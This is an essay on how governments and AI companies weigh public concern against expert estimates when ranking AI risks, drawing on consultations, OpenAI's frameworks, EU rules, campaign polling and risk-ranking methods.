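After the break-in, anyone can picture another one. It is much harder to picture a loss of control in which companies and agencies hand over one decision after another to AI until nobody can take them back, because no single step would make the news. Officials may have to look for that kind of loss of control without much public pressure. They should also avoid overestimating the chance of a catastrophe because of one vivid incident, which is better evidence of the chance of similar break-ins.

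Overreliance on AI, which pollsters rarely ask about, is now a better example of a neglected risk. If specialists found that it was eroding the skills of doctors or pilots, a government that waited for public alarm would probably act too late.

### Paying to move concern

Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people, such as Gibbs, who try to start cascades. Many are sincere, and some do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. Businesses also try to start cascades, for example by publicising enormous damages awards to win support for limits on lawsuits.

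The campaign against Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, shows how deliberately advocates can raise public concern. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that Alar would give cancer to one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. It planned to repeat its message through so many outlets that shoppers couldn't avoid hearing it. The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the story in front of an apple marked with a skull and crossbones. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000, but demand for apples had collapsed before it published the first figure. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. Some scientists still defend the campaign's evidence.

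Many people have a reason to try to shape public concern about AI. A firm that sells safety testing gains if people fear loss of control, a union gains if they fear layoffs, and a developer that wants light regulation gains if they fear falling behind China. Some people with a stake in AI also have a lot of money to spend on political influence. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. The fund was set up to influence elections, so it doesn't show that anyone has bought a change in public concern.

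The incentive to manipulate public concern grows if concern directly controls a budget. Suppose a government divides $500 million among AI risks according to each one's share of public concern. Each percentage point is then worth $5 million, so a campaign that spends $2 million and shifts concern by two points redirects $10 million of public money. If the government instead treats concern as a reason to investigate, the same campaign leads only to an investigation, which may find the worry baseless.

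Campaigners can pay for expert reports as well, so overriding public concern doesn't stop them from swaying priorities. It may even be cheaper to influence a dozen specialists than several million voters.

### Who would check the experts

Breyer wanted a small group of civil servants to set priorities across the government. They would have experience in several agencies and be protected from political pressure. When the Senate considered his nomination to the Supreme Court in 1994, Joseph Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist". Breyer had already answered this charge in his book, arguing that voters in any representative democracy delegate most decisions, and that Congress and the public could follow a single group with published criteria more easily than hundreds of scattered choices. Zubler accepted much of this but thought Breyer underestimated ordinary people, since workers judge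 the dangers of their own jobs fairly accurately.

Breyer modeled his plan on the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews major federal regulations for the White House. In 2001 Graham, who had worked on the 60,000-lives estimate, became its head. Heinzerling, who had testified against his appointment, showed that he had attributed a cost of $99 billion per year of life saved to an EPA standard for chloroform that the EPA had never proposed. One error doesn't refute Breyer's plan, but it took a hostile outsider who read the original studies to find it, and a body protected from political pressure might also have been protected from criticism like hers.

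Experts aren't fully independent of public fear. In 1984 the EPA assessed a fumigant called ethylene dibromide while Americans were worried about chemicals in food and groundwater. According to Kasperson and colleagues, the agency focused on food and water although it knew that fumes from leaded petrol were also a significant source of exposure. An official who used that assessment to correct the public would have been relying on work that public worries had partly shaped.

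### When officials may override, and what they owe

The case for overriding public concern is strongest when the dispute is about a fact and the gap between the two sides is much larger than the experts' likely error. In the Alar dispute, the EPA's first estimate was about 26 times lower than the campaign's, and the agency's later revision changed its figure by a factor of only about two. Even a large mistake by the EPA would have left the campaign's number far too high. For AI catastrophe, groups of specialists have given probabilities that differ by a factor of about sixty, partly because they defined catastrophe differently. It would be hard to defend overriding the public based on either figure.

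Before overriding public concern, officials should also have investigated why people are worried, and they should rely on experts who don't profit from the answer. They need to be able to move the money to other risks, since cancelling a programme that spends nothing frees no money to save lives elsewhere. They should be more reluctant to override the public if a mistake would be permanent, as it would have been for a child born beside Love Canal. If people accept the experts' facts but think a harm is unfair, the experts' greater knowledge isn't a reason to overrule them.

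Suppose a state has $10 million, and polls show that voters want it spent on detecting election deepfakes. The state's specialists think the money would prevent more harm if it helped banks stop voice-cloning fraud. The dispute is mostly about how much harm each option would prevent, records exist for both problems, and the state could switch back the following year. If the specialists' estimates still favour the banks after allowing for their own errors and for better fakes, the state can reasonably refuse the voters' first choice. This reasoning wouldn't be enough if the choice were between reducing fraud and reducing job loss, because the dispute would partly be about what people deserve.

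A state that overrode public concern would owe voters an explanation they could challenge. It should publish the estimates with their uncertainty, say who made and funded them, and acknowledge what they leave out. It should also say what evidence would change its decision, such as a fake that reached a million voters in the week before an election, and set a date to review it.

The explanation has to make sense to the people it is for. At Love Canal, the health department gave residents a sheet of test results without explaining what the numbers meant. One mother of three sick children began to cry when she saw hers and asked whether she was going to die.

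## How public concern has entered AI agendas

AI companies and governments have asked the public about AI several times since 2023. They usually promised to consider the answers but kept the decision for themselves. Some of the answers changed how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and others set the work programme of a French advisory body. It is much harder to find a risk that a company or government took up because a consultation ranked it highly. Lawsuits and legislation seem to have had more effect than consultations.

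### A public ranking for OpenAI

The most direct attempt to rank AI risks for a company took place over two weeks in June 2023. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited 1,000 Americans who matched the census on age, gender, income and region (*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, 2023). Participants completed a prompt about making AI safe for the public, which ended "I want to make sure…". As a "committed audience", OpenAI agreed to attend a discussion with some of the participants and to consider the results and respond to them, but it did not agree to act on them.

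Participants saw two statements at a time and chose the one they preferred, and they could also add their own. The organisers wrote 92 "seed" statements so that the first participants had something to vote on, and participants added 44 more. The 136 statements made 9,180 possible pairs, too many for any one person to compare. The survey website scored each statement by its wins and losses. A score of 50 means that a statement won about half its comparisons, and 67 means about two-thirds.

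| Place (of 136) | "I want to make sure…" (paraphrased) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People fully understand AI, since overreliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern | 67 |
| 2 | There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| 3 | Controls check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and block harmful answers | 64 |
| 4 | People use AI to help and not to hurt | 64 |
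| 132 | People don't get too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners | 37 |
| 134 | Governments regulate AI like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| 136 | Nobody regulates AI, and it can run wild | 20 |

The seed statements steered people towards things a company could test. One seed was that a language model should not pretend to be human. The organisers wanted results that would help OpenAI design evaluations, which are tests of how a model behaves or what it can do. Moderators also removed statements they thought nobody could act on, including one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all. People who wanted to stop AI altogether therefore could not get that view into the ranking.

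Participants wrote only a third of the statements but all of the top five. If who wrote a statement made no difference, this would happen about three times in a thousand. The organisers seem to have missed some of what people wanted to say, or at least how they wanted to say it. In most opinion polls the pollster writes every option, and a survey with only the organisers' 92 statements would have had a different winner.

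The organisers also sorted the statements into 15 categories and averaged the scores in each. The top three were oversight, understanding and governance, which all concern how to handle risks. Misuse came fourth, ahead of every other kind of risk. A category for advanced AI, including systems that "take over", came sixth, and one that combined jobs with inequality, democracy and the environment came ninth.

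The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. This is probably partly because participants had to choose between statements. Someone who fears scams may well choose "enough regulation" over "preventing scams", because they expect regulation to cover scams and other things too. Broad aims can therefore win even if every voter has a specific fear in mind. But participants gave a low score to regulating AI like nuclear weapons, so they didn't favour every statement about rules.

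The result for overreliance is also ambiguous. The winning statement combined two ideas, and a participant could have chosen it because she wanted people to understand AI better. The category for critical thinking and other mental skills came only twelfth, but it contained just three statements, so one badly worded statement could have lowered its rank. Six participants later joined the discussion with OpenAI, and some described the problem from experience. One compared AI to satellite navigation, which had stopped people memorising routes, and said she could see herself "falling into that same trap". This is some evidence that the worry was real, though the experts in the Delphi study later ranked overreliance twentieth of 24 risks by severity.

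### What OpenAI did with the ranking

In *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, posted on OpenAI's forum in September 2023, Andresen (2023) wrote that the ranked list would inform "model evaluations and release criteria". OpenAI's written response, which the organisers published in October, was more cautious. The company agreed that overreliance needed "more thorough evaluation" but pointed out that it had already discussed the problem when it released GPT-4. Most of the response listed existing projects, such as grants to ten teams for experiments with democratic input. The closest thing to a commitment was a promise to support research and partnerships in line with the organisers' recommendations. OpenAI didn't name a test, set a date or say what result would delay a release.

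Two months later OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties a model's release to tests for catastrophic risks. The four risk areas OpenAI tracked did not include overreliance.

A test with a similar name followed in autumn 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* announced that the company would add "emotional reliance" to its standard safety tests for future models, and by GPT-5.1 OpenAI had included it in its pre-release review. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the test checks whether a model's answers break the company's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. It doesn't measure whether people trust the answers too much, so it wouldn't detect the problem if Marta, the bookkeeper, copied a wrong tax figure from a chatbot without checking it.

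OpenAI began routine testing for emotional dependence, which the public had placed near the bottom of a 2023 ranking. The testing came soon after Adam Raine's parents sued the company over his suicide, which suggests that deaths and lawsuits mattered more than the ranking. If OpenAI had followed the ranking closely, it might have been slower to test.

There is also a practical reason the other test didn't come first. The Collective Intelligence Project had recommended comparing how often people believe the same false claim from a model and from a person, and following users long enough to see whether their skills decline. Both need human participants, and the second could take years. But a company can automatically check a model's answers for signs of emotional dependence before each release.

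### Citizens and experts before the Paris summit

France hosted an international AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. In autumn 2024, Sciences Po, the French digital council and several partners ran a consultation for it. They invited citizens to propose ideas online and vote on them, while the non-profit The Future Society consulted experts. They promised to present a summary to the summit's organisers in December 2024, according to *AI and Democracy*, a page from the consultation platform Make.org.

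*What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), Make.org's report on the citizens' part, records 11,661 participants, 575 proposals and 121,325 votes. People could vote for a proposal, against it or neutrally. Make.org treated a proposal as popular if more than 63% of its votes were in favour, and as controversial if fewer than 55% were in favour and more than 20% against. It then grouped similar proposals into 15 popular and nine controversial ideas.

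The popular ideas included monitoring the spread of AI and keeping it under human control, limiting AI to certain uses, and managing its effects on work. Stopping the use of AI was one of the controversial ideas, but French participants could at least propose it, unlike the Americans in 2023. The consultation asked for ideas that would serve the public good, and participants could support all of them without giving anything up, so it didn't rank risks. Anyone could take part, so the votes are also a poor guide to what the whole population thinks.

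The Future Society consulted more than 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations. Its *Citizens and Experts Unite* lists five priorities from the whole exercise: global governance, shared safety standards, education about AI, environmental sustainability, and AI for public purposes such as health care.

Some of this matches the summit's official statement. In it, countries supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs and an observatory to study its energy use, and they made sustainability and the future of work two of their six priorities. But the statement doesn't mention the consultation, and governments had plenty of other reasons to discuss jobs and energy. They also gave priority to making innovation "thrive" and encouraging the use of AI, which fits badly with the popular idea of limiting AI to certain uses.

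The summit as a whole moved away from risk. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that leaders preferred to talk about speeding up AI progress, while some side events discussed loss of human control. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* also criticises a turn from caution to "boosterism". If the citizens' votes had guided the agenda, we would expect leaders to have at least discussed where AI should not be used.

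Specialist organisations could sometimes trace their influence more easily. Partnership on AI says in *The AI Action Summit* that its guidelines informed a pledge covering the rights of workers who prepare data for AI systems. No similar evidence links the citizens' votes to the summit's decisions.

In a later French consultation, the government's advisory council on AI and digital technology, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, committed more clearly to acting on the results. It consulted 6,122 people online between December 2025 and January 2026. The council's *Digital Technology is a Collective Matter* states that it adopted the respondents' priorities and is using them to steer its projects. The top priority was the quality and reliability of information, at 64%.

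Here public concern set an agenda, but only for an advisory body. The council also admits that managers and senior professionals made up 45% of respondents and manual workers only 0.4%, or about 24 people. More responses from manual workers could easily change the ranking, since warehouse workers, for example, might care more about keeping their jobs than about the reliability of information.

### A survey on how models should behave

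OpenAI's largest published effort to use public input concerned its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant read five to 20 prompts on subjects where people may reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their choices.

OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same four answers according to the Model Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, random rankings would agree half the time, on average. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

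The 80% agreement may overstate how well the Model Spec matches public opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that its ranking model had been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it read the rules. Some of the agreement could therefore come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's staff decided which to accept. The staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. They were less willing to change the Model Spec's highest-ranking rules, which other instructions can't override. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

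This is the clearest case of public input changing a company's document, but it can't show which risks worry people most. Participants could show that they preferred a franker answer about politics, but not whether they thought OpenAI should hire more people to prevent cyberattacks. They also judged each answer separately, and OpenAI notes that somebody might accept erotic content in one conversation without considering what the same rule would mean for children.

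OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still describes such exercises as a way for people to influence the company's models. OpenAI seems more willing to let the public influence how a chatbot talks than which dangers could stop the chatbot's release.

### How specialists drew up the lists of risks

OpenAI decides which dangers could stop a release in its Preparedness Framework. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets five conditions for the risks it tracks most closely:

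- Someone can explain how advanced AI would cause the harm.
- Tests can measure the abilities that would make it possible.
- It could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- People could not have caused it in the same way with the tools available in 2021.
- It would happen at once, or nobody could repair the damage.

Three areas met these conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. The company consults its own researchers, academics, independent specialists, industry groups and the US government about the list, and considers legal requirements. It doesn't mention consulting the public. It also drew on a similar framework from Meta for its conditions, so one company's idea of a serious risk can spread to others.

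These conditions leave out much of what worries people. If four million workers each lost $50,000 a year, the total loss of $200 billion would count as severe. But layoffs usually happen gradually and governments can compensate people, so job loss would probably fail the last condition. Overreliance would probably fail it too, since skills fade slowly and people can often relearn them. There is a case for such a list, because a company can't stop every release over every possible harm, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a complete list of the harms that matter.

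OpenAI tracked persuasion, the ability of AI to change people's beliefs or behaviour, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, but removed it in April 2025. It said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI will instead address persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

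The change removed a possible reason to hold back a model. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). Under that rule, a model that was too good at manipulating people could have been held back. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI did not even keep persuasion among the areas it studies for possible future tracking, and that similar frameworks at other companies had never included it.

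OpenAI's decision went against public concern, since impersonation and false information were the top worries in the 2024 American survey. It didn't clearly follow expert opinion either, because the Delphi panel later ranked false information fifth by severity. OpenAI could fairly reply that deepfakes did little measurable harm in the 2024 elections. But its definition counts deaths, injuries and money, and somebody might win an election by manipulating voters without causing any of these on the required scale. Many people would still consider that a very serious harm.

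Manipulation returned to OpenAI's published commitments a year later, through European Union law. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. Developers who sign it must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Job loss and overreliance aren't among the four, though developers must also look for other systemic risks.

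In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet the code and a Californian law on advanced AI (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers the same four risks.

| Risk | First Preparedness Framework (2023) | Second version (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Covered |
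| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Under study | Covered |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Covered |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked | Removed | Covered |
| Loss of control | Tracked as "model autonomy" | Self-improvement tracked, other parts under study | Covered |

OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it handles the most serious risks, so manipulation may count for less in practice than the last column suggests. Even so, a European code put manipulation on OpenAI's agenda, which public worry had not done directly.

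The code's list could spread beyond OpenAI. The evaluator METR based its *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers, mainly on the code's chapter on safety.

Public concern may have influenced the European rules through elected politicians. Fortune reported that members of the European Parliament objected to a draft of the code because it seemed to make tests for disinformation voluntary. This is limited evidence of public influence, because politicians can have their own reasons to fear disinformation, especially shortly before an election.

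### Polls and messages in campaigns

Lobbyists use polls to persuade legislators that voters are on their side. In 2024, both sides did this over SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, told respondents that the bill would require safety tests, and found that most supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents that it could impose heavy fines on small startups, and found more opposition than support. Each sponsor described the bill in a way that suited its own position, so neither poll alone was a reliable guide to what voters wanted. The governor later vetoed the bill.

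Campaigners also use surveys to choose what to talk about. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) describe doing this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They work for organisations that want stronger action on AI risks, including human extinction. They think warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public, so they looked for subjects that would work better.

An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each of the 15 questions showed four messages, and respondents chose the most and least compelling, so they could not rate every message highly. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about extinction came last.

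Three messages are too few to judge a theme with much confidence. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, accounted for most of the low score for mental health. The three messages on extinction may simply have been poor. People judged how compelling each message was, but nobody counted how many then signed a petition or called a politician. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, which is a bad sign for a campaign that wants them to demand new laws.

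Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that the choice of theme matters because they want to create "policy demand", meaning public pressure for rules that would reduce AI's risks. They recommend stories of harm that people can easily picture, "regardless of how common they may be", and cite the public response to Adam Raine's death. Internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until stories about suicides appeared in August 2025. This approach deliberately uses availability, as the campaign against Alar did.

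A campaign can honestly start with what people already care about, and one rule may well help with several risks. An independent audit, for example, could check both how a model responds to children and whether it helps people build weapons. But a legislator who hears from a thousand angry parents may conclude that they want action on children, when the campaign's organisers mainly want protection against a catastrophe.

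### Choosing a risk or justifying a decision

We can test whether public concern changed which risks got attention by asking what would have happened if people had worried about something else. State laws on companion chatbots and election deepfakes are fairly good evidence that it did. Legislators wrote rules about the particular harms that had alarmed people, and it is hard to believe they would have written the same rules if people had been worried about jobs instead.

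The consultations do worse, since the leaders in Paris could probably have issued much the same statement without the citizens' votes. Later uses of those votes show how easily people can cite a consultation in support of somebody else's priorities. In *10 AI Governance Priorities*, Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues (2025) report how 44 civil society organisations ranked ten proposals after the summit. Legally binding limits on the most dangerous systems came first. The paper describes the exercise as building on a consultation of more than 11,000 citizens, who might have agreed with the ranking but were not asked about it.

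So far, public concern has had more effect on which risks legislatures address than on which risks companies treat as reasons to stop a release. Legislatures have mostly responded after a death or a frightening new technology gave them a specific harm to write into a bill. Consultations have mainly affected how models behave and how organisations justify their plans. These conclusions rest on a handful of cases, and influence inside a company or ministry can be hard to see from outside. For example, OpenAI's staff may have given overreliance more thought because of the 2023 exercise, even if no published test shows it.

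A campaign of the kind that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend would make the difference harder to see. Suppose it persuades Marta and a colleague to send the same letter about their jobs to their representatives, and the letters help to pass a law that requires tests for loss of control. Marta would probably be pleased, because she wanted the government to address that risk first. Her colleague wanted help with retraining, which the law would not give him.

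## Ways to combine public concern with expert assessment

Officials who consult the public usually decide afterwards how much the answers should count. They could settle this in advance by asking the public how bad each kind of harm is and asking experts how much of it to expect. They could also measure public concern separately and report it beside expected harm. Ordinary people could rank the risks after reading the evidence, or a citizens' assembly could recommend which to address first.

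### Experts estimate the harm and the public weighs it

Suppose a state can pay either for software that would stop $6 million of voice-cloning fraud or for retraining that would save 150 people from long unemployment. Experts can supply both figures, but they have no special knowledge of how much stolen money is as bad as one person's long unemployment, so the state asks a sample of residents. If their average answer is $30,000, the retraining is worth $4.5 million and the state should buy the software. If it is $50,000, the retraining is worth $7.5 million and should come first.

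The British government does something similar for accidental deaths. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005), a guide for officials, describes surveys that ask what people would pay for a safety feature that cuts their yearly risk of death from 8 to 4 in 100,000. If the average answer were £47, a group of 25,000 people would pay about £1.2 million in total, and the feature would save one of them a year on average. The Treasury valued preventing a death at £1.25 million in 2002 prices, nearly all of it based on what people said they would pay. Researchers found similar values for rail accidents and fires.

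An official therefore has a usable weight for sudden accidental death, but would need new surveys for most AI harms, and these are hard to do well. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (2005) points out in *A Standard Multi-Attribute Representation of Policy Options* that people can't "read off" answers to such unfamiliar questions. They have to work them out from their general values, and the wording of a question can influence their answers.

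People usually want more money to accept a risk than they would pay to avoid it. Marta, the bookkeeper, might pay $2,000 to protect her job from AI for a year but want $20,000 to give up protection she already had. Which amount to use depends on whether she has a right to the protection, and we can't determine that from the amounts themselves.

### Where facts and values resist separation

The public's weights may include factual mistakes. Hammitt cites a survey in which people would pay more to avoid catching HIV from a blood transfusion than to avoid hepatitis, even when the risk was 4 in a million for HIV and 300 in a million for hepatitis. Taken literally, their answers mean they thought one HIV infection was more than 75 times as bad as one hepatitis infection. Some may have meant this, since HIV was still usually fatal at the time. Others may have ignored the probabilities or not known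 what hepatitis does. An analyst who used 75 as a weight would be treating any such mistakes as part of people's values.

Expert estimates also include values. Bostrom notes that some definitions of risk use the worst possible outcome and others use the average loss. Suppose one hazard will certainly kill 100 people, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50,000. The first has twice the average loss (100 deaths against 50), but the second has a worst outcome 500 times as large. Two experts could agree on every number and still rank the hazards differently because they define risk differently.

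Experts' jobs may also affect how they judge risks. In research that Bostrom cites, university scientists saw greater risks in nuclear power and radioactive waste than scientists who worked as business consultants did.

Before anyone estimates risks, someone has to decide how to group the hazards, which *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* treats as a value choice, and which options to compare. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cite a 1970s comparison of coal and nuclear power that left out the option of slowing growth in electricity demand. An official could make the same mistake with AI by asking experts which safety test would best protect teenagers who use companion chatbots, without asking whether teenagers should have them.

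The division of labour is still useful, because a critic can see whether a decision depends more on the experts' estimates or the public's weights. Officials could also let the public comment on the list of harms before the experts start, and ask the experts to report results under more than one definition of risk.

### The Treasury's concern scale

The British guidance also covers concerns that are hard to value in money. Officials carry out an expert risk assessment and a separate assessment of public concern before they develop options. They score concern from 1 to 5 on each of six indicators, with 5 the highest.

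| Indicator | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Society knows the hazard well and has experience of it | The hazard is wholly new |
| Understanding | Most people understand it in detail | Everyone understands it poorly |
| Fairness | Harm and rewards fall fairly | A small minority gains at everyone else's extreme expense |
| Fear | Effects are trivial and temporary | Effects are catastrophic, permanent and highly feared |
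| Control | People feel they choose the risk and control it | People feel others impose it and they have no control |
| Trust | People trust those who create and manage the risk | People distrust both |

The evidence can come from interviews, focus groups, surveys and media reports. HM Treasury would rather have a trained facilitator explore people's views than use a questionnaire that asks for the six scores directly. The facilitator should also ask how concerned people are overall, before and after the discussion, to check that the scores make sense. If a decision is urgent, officials may use specialists' estimates of what the public thinks, which is quicker but loses much of the benefit of asking people.

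Officials don't add up the six scores. The indicators overlap, since people who distrust a company may also feel they have less control, and a total would hide the reasons for concern. Suppose the scores for two AI risks both add up to 18. People understand the first risk well but think it unfair and distrust the company behind it. They trust the people managing the second and think it fair, but it is new, frightening and poorly understood. The first may call for compensation and a stricter regulator, and the second for research.

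Public concern can sometimes justify spending more on a risk than a cost-benefit analysis would support. Officials should first look for a cheaper way to address the concern, such as better communication. If that fails, they can ask people whether the extra spending is justified and show them what else the money could buy. The answers are better evidence of what people want than a poll that leaves out cost. If people remain concerned and seem to accept the cost, this may be a legitimate reason to spend more. Officials should publish their reasons and review the decision later.

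The method's main weakness is that officials can score concern carefully and then ignore it. HM Treasury wants the information to "inform but not constrain" decisions, and relies mainly on people with the relevant expertise to judge whether a concern is valid.

The familiarity indicator is also doubtful because it assumes that people worry more about unfamiliar hazards, an assumption that the 2013 repeat of the psychometric study did not support. An official could easily mistake a new hazard for a frightening one, although asking about overall concern should reveal some of these errors.

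There is little evidence of how well the scale works in practice. One of the Treasury's examples of public involvement, an open meeting about power lines in Birmingham in 2002, influenced later recommendations on exposure limits. It shows that listening to the public can affect official advice, but it happened before the Treasury published the scale. Fischhoff, whose team's work the Treasury adapted, thought, probably rightly, that even a simple application would show good faith and give the conversation some structure.

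### How a concern weight changes the order

A government that wants public concern to affect its calculations needs to give that concern a numerical weight. In 2005, Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, was already doubling the value it placed on preventing particularly feared deaths, such as those from cancer.

A more general formula is

score = harm averted per unit of money × (1 + k × concern),

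where concern runs from 0 to 1. If k is 0, concern has no effect. If k is 1, preventing the most worrying harm counts double, much like the British rule for cancer. The table applies the formula to three imaginary risks.

| Risk | Harm averted | Concern | Score if k = 1 | Score if k = 1.5 | Score if k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 0.2 | 120 | 130 | 200 |
| Y | 60 | 0.9 | 114 | 141 | 330 |
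| Z | 20 | 1.0 | 40 | 50 | 120 |

X scores 100 + 20k and Y scores 60 + 54k, so X leads until k reaches about 1.18, and Y leads after that. Z, which people fear most, scores 20 + 20k, so it is always 80 points behind X and never comes first, however large k is.

An official who followed public concern alone would fund Z first. One who used it only as a weight would choose X or Y, because the formula multiplies concern by the harm that money can prevent, so a programme that prevents no harm scores zero however worried the public is.

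This result depends on multiplying concern by harm. The simpler score described at the start, (1 − w)E + wC, adds them instead. If E is each risk's share of the harm averted in this table and C is its share of the concern, Z comes first once w is above about 0.82. Choosing between adding and multiplying therefore partly means deciding whether fear alone can ever justify a programme.

Someone still has to justify k. Moving a unit of money from X to Y averts 40 fewer units of harm, and if each unit is a life, 40 more people die. A poll can show that concern is 0.2 for X and 0.9 for Y, but not that the difference is worth 40 lives. An official might argue that living in fear is a harm, in which case k should depend on how much fear the programme would relieve. Or she might argue that harms are worse when people never agreed to them, in which case she should check that this is why people fear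 Y. As with the simpler score, she should avoid counting likelihood twice.

Surveys could help her choose k by asking people to make trade-offs. Hammitt's questionnaire included a measure called "willingness to sacrifice". If people think two risks are equally important although one kills fewer people, the difference in deaths measures how much the risks' other features matter to them. Suppose people think averting 60 units of Y is as good as averting 75 units of X. Then 75(1 + 0.2k) = 60(1 + 0.9k), so k is about 0.38 and X stays first.

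When no good estimate is available, HM Treasury recommends finding the value at which the decision would change and asking whether that value is reasonable. Here the decision changes at a k of 1.18, so one official who prefers a k of 0.3 and another who prefers 0.9 would both fund X and don't need to agree on k.

How concern is measured can matter as much as k. If X and Y both had a concern of 0.8, as human control and protecting workers roughly did in AP-NORC's September poll, X would rank first at every value of k. If a poll instead made people choose between the two, the gap in concern could be large, and the same k might then put Y first.

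### Ranking risks after reading and discussion

Most poll respondents answer within seconds and know little about the risks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh developed a way to get more considered rankings. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, describe how risk experts define the risks, choose the features that matter and write a summary sheet about each risk in a standard format. Lay people or other groups then do the ranking. A typical session has five steps:

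1. Participants read the sheets and rank the risks individually.
2. They rank the features, such as average deaths a year, by importance, and the researchers calculate a second ranking of the risks from the answers.
3. They compare the two rankings and revise their own if they wish.
4. They discuss the risks in a group and agree on a joint ranking.
5. Each person makes a final ranking, which can differ from the group's.

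The second step checks the first. If someone says deaths matter most to her but ranks the deadliest risk near the bottom, she has to decide which answer she meant.

*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) reports a test of the method on 22 risks to pupils at an imaginary middle school, including accidents, infectious diseases and violence. The two kinds of ranking were reasonably consistent, different groups produced similar results, and participants were satisfied with the process. The average correlation between two people's rankings rose from 0.59 at the start to 0.86 at the end. But all 218 participants were risk managers, so the study provides little evidence of how well the method works with the public.

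A later study did use members of the public. In autumn 2012, 26 people in Pittsburgh and Santa Monica, California, worked in three groups to rank ten threats to the United States. Each person received $100 for five to six hours' work. The four-page sheets described each threat by 17 features, including deaths, economic damage and how far people can control their exposure. The table shows how the groups ranked five of the ten threats.

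| Threat | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Rank by expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic flu | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Earthquakes | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Terrorist nuclear explosion | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Terrorist bombing | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The average correlation between two people's rankings rose from 0.29 to 0.77 in the first group and from 0.15 to 0.54 in the third. In the second it rose only from 0.44 to 0.54, which could have been due to chance. People may have learned from each other, or some may have given in to the group. Their final rankings were closer to the group's ranking than to their own first rankings, although participants said the discussions had encouraged different opinions.

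The participants mostly ranked natural disasters above terrorism, which may surprise anyone who expects dread to dominate people's rankings. We can't tell how much reading the sheets changed their minds, because nobody asked them for a ranking beforehand. They also knew they were supposed to think about the whole country, not just themselves.

They still treated the largest number of deaths in a single event as one of the most important features, rather than simply adopting the narrow view of risk that the experts held in 1979. This suggests that the public's interest in disaster potential is at least partly a considered value, since it lasted through a day of reading and argument.

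Discussion doesn't always bring people closer to official opinion. In *GM Nation?*, the small groups' doubts grew stronger as they talked. This possibility of disagreement is a reason to trust the method, because officials would learn nothing from a process that always led people to agree with them.

The groups disagreed most about the terrorist nuclear explosion, ranking it first, third and sixth. Some participants argued that terrorists had never used a nuclear weapon, and others that the weapons keep spreading and somebody would eventually use one. People who read a sheet on loss of control of AI would probably disagree similarly. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings but can't give participants a probability that the experts don't have.

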